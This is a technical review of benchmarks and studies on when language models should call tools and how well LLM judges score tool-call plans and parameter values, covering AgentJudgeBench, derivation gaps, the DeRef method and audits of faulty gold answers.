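Human labels for the 1,590 or so overruled cases, or a sample of them, would show whether the judges had correctly accepted faithful paraphrases or missed real failures. People would also need to label some traces on which all three raters agreed, because the vote can't reveal a mistake that all three share.

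### What makes a call necessary?

The three raters can't disagree with the benchmark about whether a control task needs a tool call. They are told which tasks are controls and must count any call on them as spurious, even if it helped the model. Fixing in advance whether a task needs a tool is easy to defend when the task asks for a price that Soni made up, since no model could know it, but it is less obvious that one answer suits every model for general knowledge.

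Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, a study first released in May, measure the need for a call separately for each model and question. They score an answer from 0 to 1 and define:

- Need: the model's score without the tool is below an acceptable level.
- Usefulness, which they call utility: the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- Affordability: the gain is worth the cost of the call. If the budget allows only a fixed number of calls, the best choice is the questions with the largest gains.

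A tool call can't be useful if the model's answer is already perfect, and even a needed call may not help. On word problems with large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.18 without a calculator and 0.02 with one. It needed help with most of the problems but couldn't use the calculator properly.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models with web search and a calculator, on three sets of tasks for each tool. Each model answered every question without the tool, with a forced call, and with a free choice of whether to call it. The table shows four of the results for web search. The brackets give the share of questions on which the model searched. "Best choice" means searching only when it improved the score, which is known only in hindsight.

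| Model and task | No search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, describing people, places and things | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5, the same task | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, short factual questions | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.65 (100%) | 0.68 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5, the same questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |

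The short questions come from the web-search part of the Berkeley benchmark, and their answers are either right or wrong, so it is possible to calculate how often a search helped or hurt. GPT-5.5 does best when it searches on 11% of questions, which raises its score from 0.65 to 0.76. Forcing it to search on every question gives only 0.57, so searching must have turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 19% of questions. For Llama, searching helped on 51% of questions and hurt on about 3%.

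A fixed label of "needs a search" would therefore suit Llama far better than GPT-5.5. However, some of GPT-5.5's changes may be random, because it ran at a setting that makes its answers vary. A second attempt without the tool might also have gone differently.

GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions show the same pattern. Its answers improved in 44% of the cases where it needed help, but got worse in 32% of those where it had already done well. When Wu and colleagues asked it about "Sky Blue", it described the colour and scored 1.0. Given search results about football clubs, it instead described Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58, so the usefulness of that call was −0.42.

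For these descriptions, usefulness depends on an LLM judge, which checks each claim in an answer against the web. Three annotators reviewed its verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. But they saw each verdict before deciding, and the third annotator's objections matched those of the other two hardly more often than chance. Wu and colleagues treat this as only a limited check. The scores on the calculator tasks need no judge, because a program compares each answer with the exact result.

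### One search, two verdicts

One of the short questions is "What is the birthplace of Usher?" Suppose a benchmark includes it as a control, on the grounds that a famous singer's birthplace is general knowledge. Without searching, a small model would answer Atlanta, where Usher's career began, while a large model would correctly answer Dallas. In the test, both models search and then answer correctly.

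| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score without search | 0 | 1 |
| Score with search | 1 | 1 |
| Need | Yes | No |
| Usefulness | +1 | 0 |
| Verdict under the fixed label | Spurious call | Spurious call |
| Verdict under measured need and usefulness | Justified call | Spurious call |

The argument for measuring whether a model needs a tool call is that the small model did what its user would want by making one. Training it to avoid such calls would teach it to give the wrong answer, "Atlanta". Measuring need also identifies harmful calls that a fixed label would count as correct, such as many of GPT-5.5's searches.

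But measured need makes models harder to compare, since each model has its own set of necessary calls. A weak model that calls a tool every time may seem to make few unnecessary calls because it needs help with almost everything. Users should also be able to insist on some calls even when the model knows the answer. A doctor who asks for a drug dose wants it from the current reference, so a model that remembers the right dose should still look it up. That call would be unnecessary under the definition of Wu and colleagues.

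Need also depends on how reliable an answer has to be. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times without a tool and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. By this standard, a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of being counted as needing a tool for it, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The four models' decisions about whether to call a tool didn't match this measured need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. A more lenient threshold would change some calls from justified to spurious, so even a measured standard depends on the researcher's choice of threshold.

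Judging the decision to call a tool by whether the call was useful relies on information the model didn't have. A model may have some indication of whether it can answer without searching, but the search results aren't available until after it makes the call. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these predicted whether a call was needed much more reliably than whether it would be useful. It therefore seems fairer to judge the decision to call by need, and the whole system, including the quality of the search results, by usefulness.

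In a benchmark, a fixed label works well for questions about live prices, private records and anything the user wants from a source. For general knowledge questions, it is worth also running the model without tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a middle course by varying a task's difficulty so that it clearly needs a tool at some levels and not at others. They found that prompts against unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones, so a developer who relies on the wrong labels could easily make a model worse.

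A run without tools would also help explain Llama-3.1-70B's result in ToolFailBench. The model answered about 22% of the controls without a call, and only 40% of those answers were correct. Perhaps it didn't know many of the answers and needed help, but the tools couldn't always have provided it. For example, a share-price tool can't explain what a price-earnings ratio is.

The presence of tools may instead have made Llama-3.1-70B answer worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered questions with and without a related but unnecessary tool, and the share they answered correctly fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. If Llama-3.1-70B answered the 250 controls well without tools, the problem would be how it behaves when tools are available, not what it knows.

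## AgentJudgeBench: judges with and without the gold calls

PluginEval's judge is always given the gold call. Most requests from real users have no gold call, so a judge must rely on the request and the tool descriptions. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures what the gold calls contribute by having six judges score the same plans with and without them.

The benchmark, released in August 2026, has 3,808 synthetic records from 15 areas of business. Each contains a request, 8 to 19 tools and a gold sequence of two to five calls. The records cover six dependency structures, which set the calls that have to wait for others. In a linear structure, each call depends on the one before it, while in a fan-in structure, several independent calls provide input to a later one. The others are fan-out, diamond (branches that split and rejoin), optional steps and loop-like sequences.

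Every request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version, with increasingly vague wording but the same gold calls. Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote a full plan for each version without running any tools. They produced 53,608 usable plans, and six judges made 321,648 evaluations of these plans in each condition.

### Four scores for one plan

A program first compares each plan with the gold calls and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

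- Tool selection is 1 minus the number of missing and extra tools, divided by the number of expected tools. It can't go below 0.
- Parameter structure is an average over the plan's calls. A call gets 1 if its parameter names match the gold call's exactly, 0.5 if it has all of them plus extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the tool isn't expected.
- Sequence is the share of positions in the gold sequence at which the plan has the same tool.
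- Coverage is the share of expected tools that appear anywhere in the plan.

Suppose that on Thursday, 10 December 2026, a user asks for a train from Shanghai to Hangzhou this Saturday and the weather there, and wants both emailed to Li. The gold calls are:

```
1. search_trains(from="Shanghai", to="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12")
2. get_weather(city="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12")
3. send_email(to="Li", body="results of 1 and 2")
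```

A model plans:

```
1. get_weather(city="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-11")
2. search_trains(from="Shanghai", to="Hangzhou", date="2026-12-12", seat="second")
3. send_email(to="Li", body="results of 1 and 2")
```

The judge gives the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four scores. Its match with the program is 1 minus the difference between their two scores, and its alignment is the average of the four matches. Here is the result for a judge that gives full marks:

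| Score | Calculation | Program | Judge | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − 0/3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Parameter structure | (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Sequence | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Coverage | 3/3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Alignment | | | | 79% |

The plan loses points for checking the weather first and for naming a seat class, though both are harmless if the train tool accepts a seat class. It loses no points for checking the weather on the wrong day, because the program compares only parameter names, not their values. If a second judge detects the wrong day and lowers the parameter structure score to 0.5, it has found the only mistake that matters to the user, but its alignment falls to 75%.

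Verma and colleagues tell the judges to ignore values, so a judge that follows its instructions wouldn't lose points this way. They have this rule because a model that plans everything in advance has to use placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. But the rule means alignment measures something much narrower than whether a plan would work.

Perfect alignment is also impossible for many plans. This plan has a sequence score of 0.33, and the closest score a judge can give is 0.5, so the best possible alignment is 92%.

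### Alignment falls as requests get vaguer

Alignment fell as difficulty rose from easy to medium to hard, for every pairing of a judge with a planning model. The first two rows below average the published results over all judges and planning models. The third row is a baseline, a judge that gives every plan full marks without reading it.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
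| Judges with gold calls | 88.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 8.0 |
| Judges without gold calls | 90.5% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 11.9 |
| Full marks for every plan | 88.9% | 84.6% | 75.5% | 13.5 |

Alignment fell about 1.5 times faster without the gold calls. A judge that always answers 1 provides a baseline. Its match on each plan equals the program's score, so its alignment is the program's average score across the plans. When most plans are mostly right, 50% is much too low a baseline, though Verma and colleagues give it as the expected alignment of a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the program's.

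On hard requests without gold calls, the real judges beat this baseline by only about three points on average. For plans by Llama-3.3-70B, they at best roughly matched it, with alignments between 83.3% and 84.6% against a baseline of 84.5%. They beat it by more on GPT-5.4's plans, at 78% to 81% against 73%, so they do find some errors without the gold calls.

Verma and colleagues report that on these hard requests all six judges score between 77% and 82%, whatever their size, and describe this as a ceiling set mainly by the task's difficulty. That range covers each judge's average, but results for individual planning models run from 69.0% for SmolLM3-3B to 84.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the ceiling depends heavily on which model wrote the plans.

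It also depends on the prompt, which tells judges to give a score of 1 unless they see a clear violation. Changing this default to 0.5 raised hard alignment by at most 1.0 point for the three strongest planning models, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, because the weaker models make more errors that a default of 1 can hide.

Some of the hard requests may also be too vague to have one right answer. Three language models checked 198 sets of rewrites, and all three agreed that the hard version still led to the same gold calls in only 77% of them. Most of the objections came from GPT-5.4. If a request no longer determines the gold calls, a judge that can't see them has no way to work them out. The medium level is also doubtful, because all three models rated it harder than the easy level in only 58% of sets.

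### Why gold calls made two judges worse

The gold calls raised alignment for two judges, barely changed it for two and lowered it for the other two. These results cover plans by the four open models.

| Judge | Change in alignment with gold calls | Sequence match without | Sequence match with |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +3.5 | 79.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.2 | 80.1% | 78.0% |
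| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.2 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.5 | 80.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.9 | 80.4% | 64.2% |

The losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini come from the order of the calls. Gemini's sequence match score fell by 16 points, while its other three match scores changed by one point or less.

Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges follow the gold order too closely and penalise other orders that would work. But the program penalises those orders too, so following the gold order should often bring a judge's scores closer to the program's. In their three case studies, Gemini has the opposite fault of being too lenient. In one, a user wanted a growth rate for bacteria in cheese, a safe storage temperature and a shelf life, and the plan left out the shelf life. The program gave the sequence 0.67. Gemini gave it 0.5 without the gold calls and 1 with them, and called the order logical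 when it gave the 1.

More than half of Gemini's loss on easy requests, though, must come from marking plans down further than the program did, rather than from excessive leniency. Llama-3.3-70B's plans scored 96.1% on these requests, so even a judge that gave all of them full marks would lose only 3.9 points of alignment. Gemini lost 9.5 points when it could see the gold calls.

The prompt may be part of the problem. It includes the question "Does the order reflect logical planning?", while the program checks whether each tool is in its gold position. The prompt lists the gold calls as "expected" but doesn't specify whether the calls must be in that order, which leaves the interpretation to each judge. PluginEval's prompt avoids this ambiguity by making the gold call the only standard.

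A similar effect occurs when judges assess text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. When it had the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a good reference summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge objected to anything the reference didn't mention. On factual questions with a single correct answer, adding the reference improved the judge's accuracy. They conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. Tool calls can also have more than one acceptable answer, since two independent calls can be made in either order.

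Verma and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the gold calls with those of an unrelated record. Gemini's alignment stayed the same on medium and hard requests and rose by 1.8 points on easy ones. They conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference it sees. But if Gemini had compared the plans with the wrong calls, nearly every plan would have failed and its alignment would have fallen sharply. More likely, having a reference made it stricter about order, whatever the reference contained. This differs from the effect Ma and colleagues found, in which judges favour a particular value stated in their input. The control should also be read with caution because its figures for hard requests with the correct gold calls are about three points lower than the main results for the same judges and planning model.

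References can clearly improve a judge's agreement with human labels. In Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Agent Planning Benchmark*, a Gemini 3 Pro judge agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 720 samples when it had reference answers and on 80.8% when it didn't. The benchmark accepts steps in a different order from the reference if that order would work. The researchers labelled the samples themselves, and the judge is a newer model, but the 11-point gain makes it hard to believe that references harm strong judges in general.

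### Reasoning, temperature and rubrics

Letting the judge reason before it answered made almost no difference to alignment. Verma and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with reasoning on and off in 24 settings, and alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points. Varying the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points in the two pairings they tested.

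The prompt mattered more. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's plans, a structured rubric that defined each score raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a short, open instruction. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B's plans, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it slightly on hard ones.

Unlike the open instruction, the rubric also tells the judge to ignore parameter values and give a score of 1 by default. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the judge the program's rules. A judge with the open instruction could lose alignment with the program by penalizing a wrong date.

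### How far the judges agree with one another

With the gold calls, pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Without them, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56, largely because the judges then nearly always give a score of 1, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, references instead raised agreement among judges of text, from an average of 76.6% to 81.4% across 11 open models.

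A kappa of 0.42 also makes the judges look further apart than they are, because ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0.5 and 1 as seriously as one between 0 and 1. In the two pairs of judges with published counts, about 95% or more of the disagreements involve a score of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest kappa, 0.23, and in their most common disagreement Claude gave 1 and GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5.

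As with Kohli's panel of nine, combining the judges didn't help much. On hard requests without gold calls, the six together reached 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge.

Scores of 0.5 are also a problem when a developer needs a pass or fail. To test this, Verma and colleagues changed every 0.5 to whichever verdict the program's score favoured. GPT-OSS-20B, which gives 0.5 more than a quarter of the time, rose from 84.0% to 97.0% and ranked first. They therefore recommend it for pass-or-fail systems, but the conversion counts every uncertain answer as correct. A developer without gold calls has no program score to convert those answers with, so the result doesn't support the recommendation.

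### A program in place of human labels

Verma and colleagues use a program as the standard because people couldn't label hundreds of thousands of verdicts, and another language model would be open to the same doubts as the judges. The program is also perfectly consistent. But anyone who has the gold calls can run it and get all four scores at almost no cost. A judge with gold calls is useful for questions a program can't settle, such as whether "Shanghai City" means "Shanghai", but the benchmark leaves those out. It also leaves out wrong dates, the most common parameter error in PluginEval.

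Automated checks are often too strict. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with experts' verdicts on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found 11 disagreements. In eight, the benchmark had failed a successful run. One user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The model correctly answered $708, but the check required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The researchers' own benchmark checks the state of the simulated environment first and uses a language model to judge only what those checks can't cover. It agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs and was too strict in all 19 disagreements.

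A strict standard makes strict judges look better than they are. To measure how much this affects AgentJudgeBench, Verma and colleagues had people review the program's scores for 120 hard records, 20 from each dependency structure.

| Score | Agreed with the program |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 111 of 120 (92.5%) |
| Parameter structure | 99 of 120 (82.5%) |
| Sequence | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Coverage | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |
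| All | 445 of 480 (92.7%) |

About 16 of the 21 disagreements on parameter structure were over extra parameters, like the seat class above, that the tool allowed but the gold call didn't include. Disagreements on tool selection included reasonable extra calls and tools with different names that did the same job.

The 92.7% agreement rate is probably too high. The annotators saw the program's score before they agreed or disagreed with it, and only one person reviewed each record. The 97.5% agreement on sequence scores is especially surprising. In the paper's own worked example, a model swaps two independent checks on a bank transaction, and the program lowers the sequence score to 0.33. Verma and colleagues consider both readings of that plan defensible, yet their annotators almost never objected to a sequence score. Annotators who scored the plans blind might well have objected more often.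 The annotators were also judging the program's four scores, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the plans would have worked.

### Closest to the program, closest to people

The researchers then used the annotators' corrections to compare each judge with people on the same 120 records.

| Judge, with gold calls | Alignment with the program | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
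| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |

QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with people, by about five points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from last place in agreement with the program to second in agreement with people. Verma and colleagues attribute these differences to the program's strictness. People accepted some plans that the program marked down, so a judge that also marked them down would agree more with the program and less with people. If so, QwQ-32B reproduced more of the program's excessive strictness than GPT-OSS-120B did.

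The explanation is plausible, but the rule about extra parameters can only be part of it. Removing parameter structure from the full results didn't change the ranking of the judges by alignment with the program. Crediting every extra parameter as correct changed each judge's score by less than 0.1 points.

The size of the drops is also hard to explain. The annotators corrected 35 of 480 scores. Even if every correction turned a perfect match into a complete mismatch, a judge's alignment would fall by only 35/480, or 7.3 points. Alignment fell by more than that for four of the six judges, and by about 10 points for Gemini. The comparison with people must therefore differ from the one with the program in some other way too.

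The two leading judges were also only 0.7 points apart when scored against the program, a small gap for 120 records. The human study is therefore weak evidence for choosing GPT-OSS-120B, though it is a good reason not to choose QwQ-32B solely for its alignment with the program. A firmer comparison would need several annotators to score the plans without seeing the program's scores and to check the values as well as the names.

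## When a correct value is not visible to the judge

Verma and colleagues told the judges in AgentJudgeBench to ignore parameter values, whereas Ma and colleagues, in a study released in October 2026, had judges check only those values. The judges in Ma's study have no gold call. They see one proposed value at a time, called the candidate, and give it a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely it is to be correct.

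The judge reads the user's request, the last few steps of the run and a description of the parameter. It gets only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. Ma and colleagues shortened the input because agents in real use often work with shortened input too. For example, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can trim tool results of more than 500 characters outside the last two turns.

Shortening a judge's input can hide the evidence for a correct value. In one run, a user wanted to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it in Brisbane. The agent correctly copied the vehicle ID 657356933 from a search result, but the ID appeared almost 3,000 characters into that result. All four judges that scored it rejected it.

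### Five ways to arrive at a correct value

Ma and colleagues sort values by where they come from, and call each route a derivation path.

| Path | Source of the correct value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Text in the part of the run that the judge sees | The user writes "Lisbon" and the call has `city="Lisbon"` |
| History-only | Text in the full run that is missing from the judge's input | The vehicle ID far down a search result |
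| Format | Text that matches after a change of format | "15 December 2026" becomes "2026-12-15" |
| Default | The schema's default, for something the user didn't mention | `image_quality="high"` |
| No source | No matching text, often because the value has to be inferred | "This Saturday" becomes "2026-12-12" |

A program tests the paths in this order and assigns the first that fits. It doesn't count the parameter's description as visible text, so a default has its own path even when the judge can read it. The program matches strings, not meanings, so it can count a value as visible because the same word appears in the request for another reason.

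### The derivation gap

The derivation gap measures how much less often a judge accepts correct values when they aren't visible:

gap for a path = acceptance of correct visible values − acceptance of correct values on that path

A judge accepts a value if its score passes a threshold, but judges use the scale very differently. On ComplexFuncBench, the travel benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, one judge scores 80% of correct values above 0.002, while another scores 80% of them above 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each judge and benchmark, at the score where the judge accepts exactly 80% of all correct values. This removes differences in the judges' overall strictness but keeps the differences between paths.

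For example, with its threshold set this way on FC-RewardBench, a benchmark of single requests, Qwen3.8-27B accepts 86.6% of correct visible values but only 50.5% of correct defaults.

The study covers seven judges. CLM and Jev are scoring models that return only a probability, and the other five are open language models. The third benchmark, FinTrace, consists of financial queries. The ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace columns combine all four paths other than "visible".

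| Judge | Defaults, FC-RewardBench | Not visible, ComplexFuncBench | Not visible, FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 22.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 34.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 33.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Every gap in the table is statistically significant. On ComplexFuncBench, the gap for history-only values is 56 to 81 points. Larger judges aren't clearly better, since the largest Qwen model has a bigger gap for defaults than the two smaller ones.

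A judge could be right to distrust values without a visible source if such values were usually wrong. But on FC-RewardBench, 77% of default values are correct, compared with 75% of visible ones. On ComplexFuncBench, history-only and visible values are also correct at almost the same rate. On FinTrace, however, only 45% of values with no source are correct, compared with 97.5% of visible ones, so some of the judge's distrust there may be reasonable caution.

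The gap matters more for whole calls than for single values, because one rejected value blocks the whole call. Ma and colleagues looked at correct ComplexFuncBench calls that contained both visible and non-visible values. In 70% to 95% of these calls, depending on the judge, a non-visible value got the lowest score, compared with 49% expected by chance.

### Hiding the source of a correct value

The judges may lack information, since the vehicle ID wasn't in their input. But the defaults on FC-RewardBench suggest another cause, because the input there was complete and included the default. Ma and colleagues tested these explanations by changing where a value came from while keeping the value the same.

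Suppose a user originally asks for the weather in Lisbon. In the altered version, the user asks for the weather in the city saved for a sister's wedding, and an earlier tool result lists eight saved cities with a note on each. Only Lisbon's note mentions the wedding. Oslo comes first, and the test places Lisbon either second, where the judge can see it, or last, beyond the 1,000-character cut. The judge scores Lisbon, Oslo and, in about two thirds of cases, a wrong city that appears nowhere.

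The test contains 257 requests altered in this way and reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no score threshold. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct value a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 100%, a judge that guesses gets 50%, and a judge below 50% tends to prefer wrong values.

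| Judge | Correct value visible | Correct value hidden | Hidden, against the visible wrong value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 91.9% | 43.7% | 34.2% |
| Jev | 99.9% | 45.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.6% | 49.0% | 39.9% |

When Lisbon is hidden, the judges usually score Oslo higher. Missing information can't fully explain this, because the judges can see Oslo's note, and it doesn't mention the wedding. That omission is a reason to reject Oslo even without knowing the right answer.

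The middle column also includes the wrong values that appear nowhere. Because the column is a weighted average, it implies an AUROC of about 58% to 70% against those values alone. So the judges do a little better than guessing when neither value is visible, but visible wrong values bring them below 50%.

Three of the judges could also read the complete history, and with it they recovered to between 98.4% and 99.9%. On ComplexFuncBench, the complete history narrowed the gap for history-only values by 38 to 63 points. It didn't help with values that have no matching source, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC on those values by 14 points.

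Repeating a default that was already in the judge's input also helped little. One request asked for details of a person's internships without naming an organisation, so the correct value was the default, "Not specified". All four judges scored this value below their thresholds. Ma and colleagues added a line to such inputs that repeated the default and listed any related words in the request, but acceptance changed by at most 6 points. The judges needed an explicit statement that the default applied to the request.

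Showing judges text that contains a value can also make them accept it when it is wrong. The researchers took 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the hidden history and added the passages containing them to the input. With a threshold of 0.5, CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B each accepted between 28 and 49 of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two, so judges differ a good deal in how well they check values against such passages.

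### Deriving the value before seeing the candidate

If judges rely on a stated value, one remedy is to supply it. In DeRef, a method from Ma and colleagues, a second model called the deriver reads the complete history and the schema but doesn't see the candidate. It writes up to three sentences on what the value should be and where it comes from, or writes that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then reads this derived reference along with its usual shortened input.

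For the internship request, the deriver wrote that the user had named no organisation, so the parameter should take its default. Three judges then scored the value above their thresholds, and the fourth scored it exactly at its threshold. Across all 185 correct defaults, acceptance rose from 51–66% to 73–86%.

AUROC improved for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. The gains were largest on ComplexFuncBench:

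| Judge | Shortened input | Complete history | Shortened input with derived reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4% | Not tested | 85.6% |
| Jev | 75.0% | 79.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 66.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9% | 85.5% | 95.1% |

In the relocation test with the source hidden, the derived reference brought every judge back to at least 98.4%.

The deriver was Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges, so the remedy doesn't depend on a stronger model. It depends partly on working out the value before seeing the candidate. Qwen3.8-27B reached 90.3% when it read the complete history and reasoned step by step with the candidate in view, and 96.0% when it worked out the value first and then judged without further reasoning. On ComplexFuncBench, a deriver that saw the candidate gave the wrong candidate as the expected value in 6.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% for a deriver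 that hadn't seen it.

A program can't always replace the judge by comparing the candidate with the derived value, because the deriver doesn't always give a single clear value. When Ma and colleagues reduced each reference to the value a program could extract, Qwen3.8-27B lost 1.4 points on ComplexFuncBench where there was such a value and 22.4 points where there wasn't. The judge can still use a reference that describes the value without stating it plainly.

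The remedy doesn't remove the gap entirely. For history-only values on ComplexFuncBench, a gap of 26 to 38 points remained, which was larger than the gap with the complete history. On FinTrace, the gap for values with no source didn't shrink for three of the four judges. Writing a derived reference for ComplexFuncBench also took about 7 seconds, compared with about 0.12 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B to score a value. However, all candidates for the same parameter can share one reference.

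A reference written by a model could also vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues generated their references twice more, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.8 points. The default scorer for LiveMCPBench looks much less stable. Before judging a run, it uses a model to write a new list of key points for the task. Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied too, so the changing key points explain only part of this range.

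None of the judges in the study was a leading commercial model, so the size of the gap for a judge like PluginEval's GPT-5.2 is unknown.

### Changing one value in the reference

A judge that relies on a reference will also rely on it when the reference is wrong. Ma and colleagues took derived references that gave the correct value and replaced only that value with a wrong one.

In one case, a user asked for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon". The original reference gave 17:00 and the altered one gave 15:00, but both quoted those words. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also given the user's request both times. With the altered reference, its score for 17:00 fell from 0.99 to less than 0.01, and its score for 15:00 rose from less than 0.01 to 0.99.

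That example is extreme, since all four judges reversed both verdicts in only 14 of the 749 cases from FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench. The average effect was still large. Depending on the judge and benchmark, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58 points.

On FinTrace, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points, less than on the other two benchmarks. The wrong values in those benchmarks came from real models, while a program generated FinTrace's, for example by replacing a company's stock symbol with one from another query. Before the change, the judges had rejected nearly all of FinTrace's wrong values. Yet acceptance of the correct value fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. A wrong reference can therefore make a judge reject a correct value even when it doesn't make the judge accept the wrong one.

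By contrast, the judges that Lee and colleagues tested often did not follow false references that contradicted their own knowledge. When the researchers used a judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the judge followed it almost as well as a true one. Judges also followed plausible false references more often than random ones. On science questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by 60 points with random false references but by only 13 with plausible ones.

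Judges rarely know what the values in a tool call should be, and mistakes in gold calls tend to be plausible because a person or a capable model wrote the calls. A judge is therefore likely to accept many of the mistakes that occur in benchmarks.

### How often the gold answer is wrong

PluginEval's reviewers rejected less than 4% of its gold records, but audits of other benchmarks have found many more errors. τ-bench, an older version of τ²-Bench, has agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of its 50 airline tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Nine tasks had expected actions that broke the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had an error in the database or the grading.

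They then scored 13 models on consistency, measured as the chance of completing a task in all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers used very low success rates as one sign of a fault, and removing tasks that nearly every model fails raises the average. But they also checked each task by hand, and a model that follows the policy can't pass a task whose answer breaks that policy.

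Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already audited the same tasks in *SABER*. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Both found fault with 20, and neither found fault with 21. Kirgis and colleagues marked exactly half the tasks as faulty, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.64.

Experts can thus disagree even about which gold answers are wrong. Given the same assignment, GPT-5 marked 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, plus 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 24 of the 25, plus 9 others. The humans did their check after the models' first pass, which may have made the agreement between humans and models look better than it was.

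Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* is a corrected version that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The maintainers also released corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

The Berkeley benchmark has a different kind of fault, in how it stores its answers. It puts the acceptable values for each parameter in a list, which causes trouble when the correct value is itself a list of lists. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a tool that finds common elements needs three lists of numbers:

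```
find_common_elements(arrays=[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]])
```

The checker treats the three lists in the gold answer as alternatives and requires the model to supply only one, so a model that writes exactly the gold value fails. A language model judge given the same answer file could make the same mistake unless its prompt explains the format.

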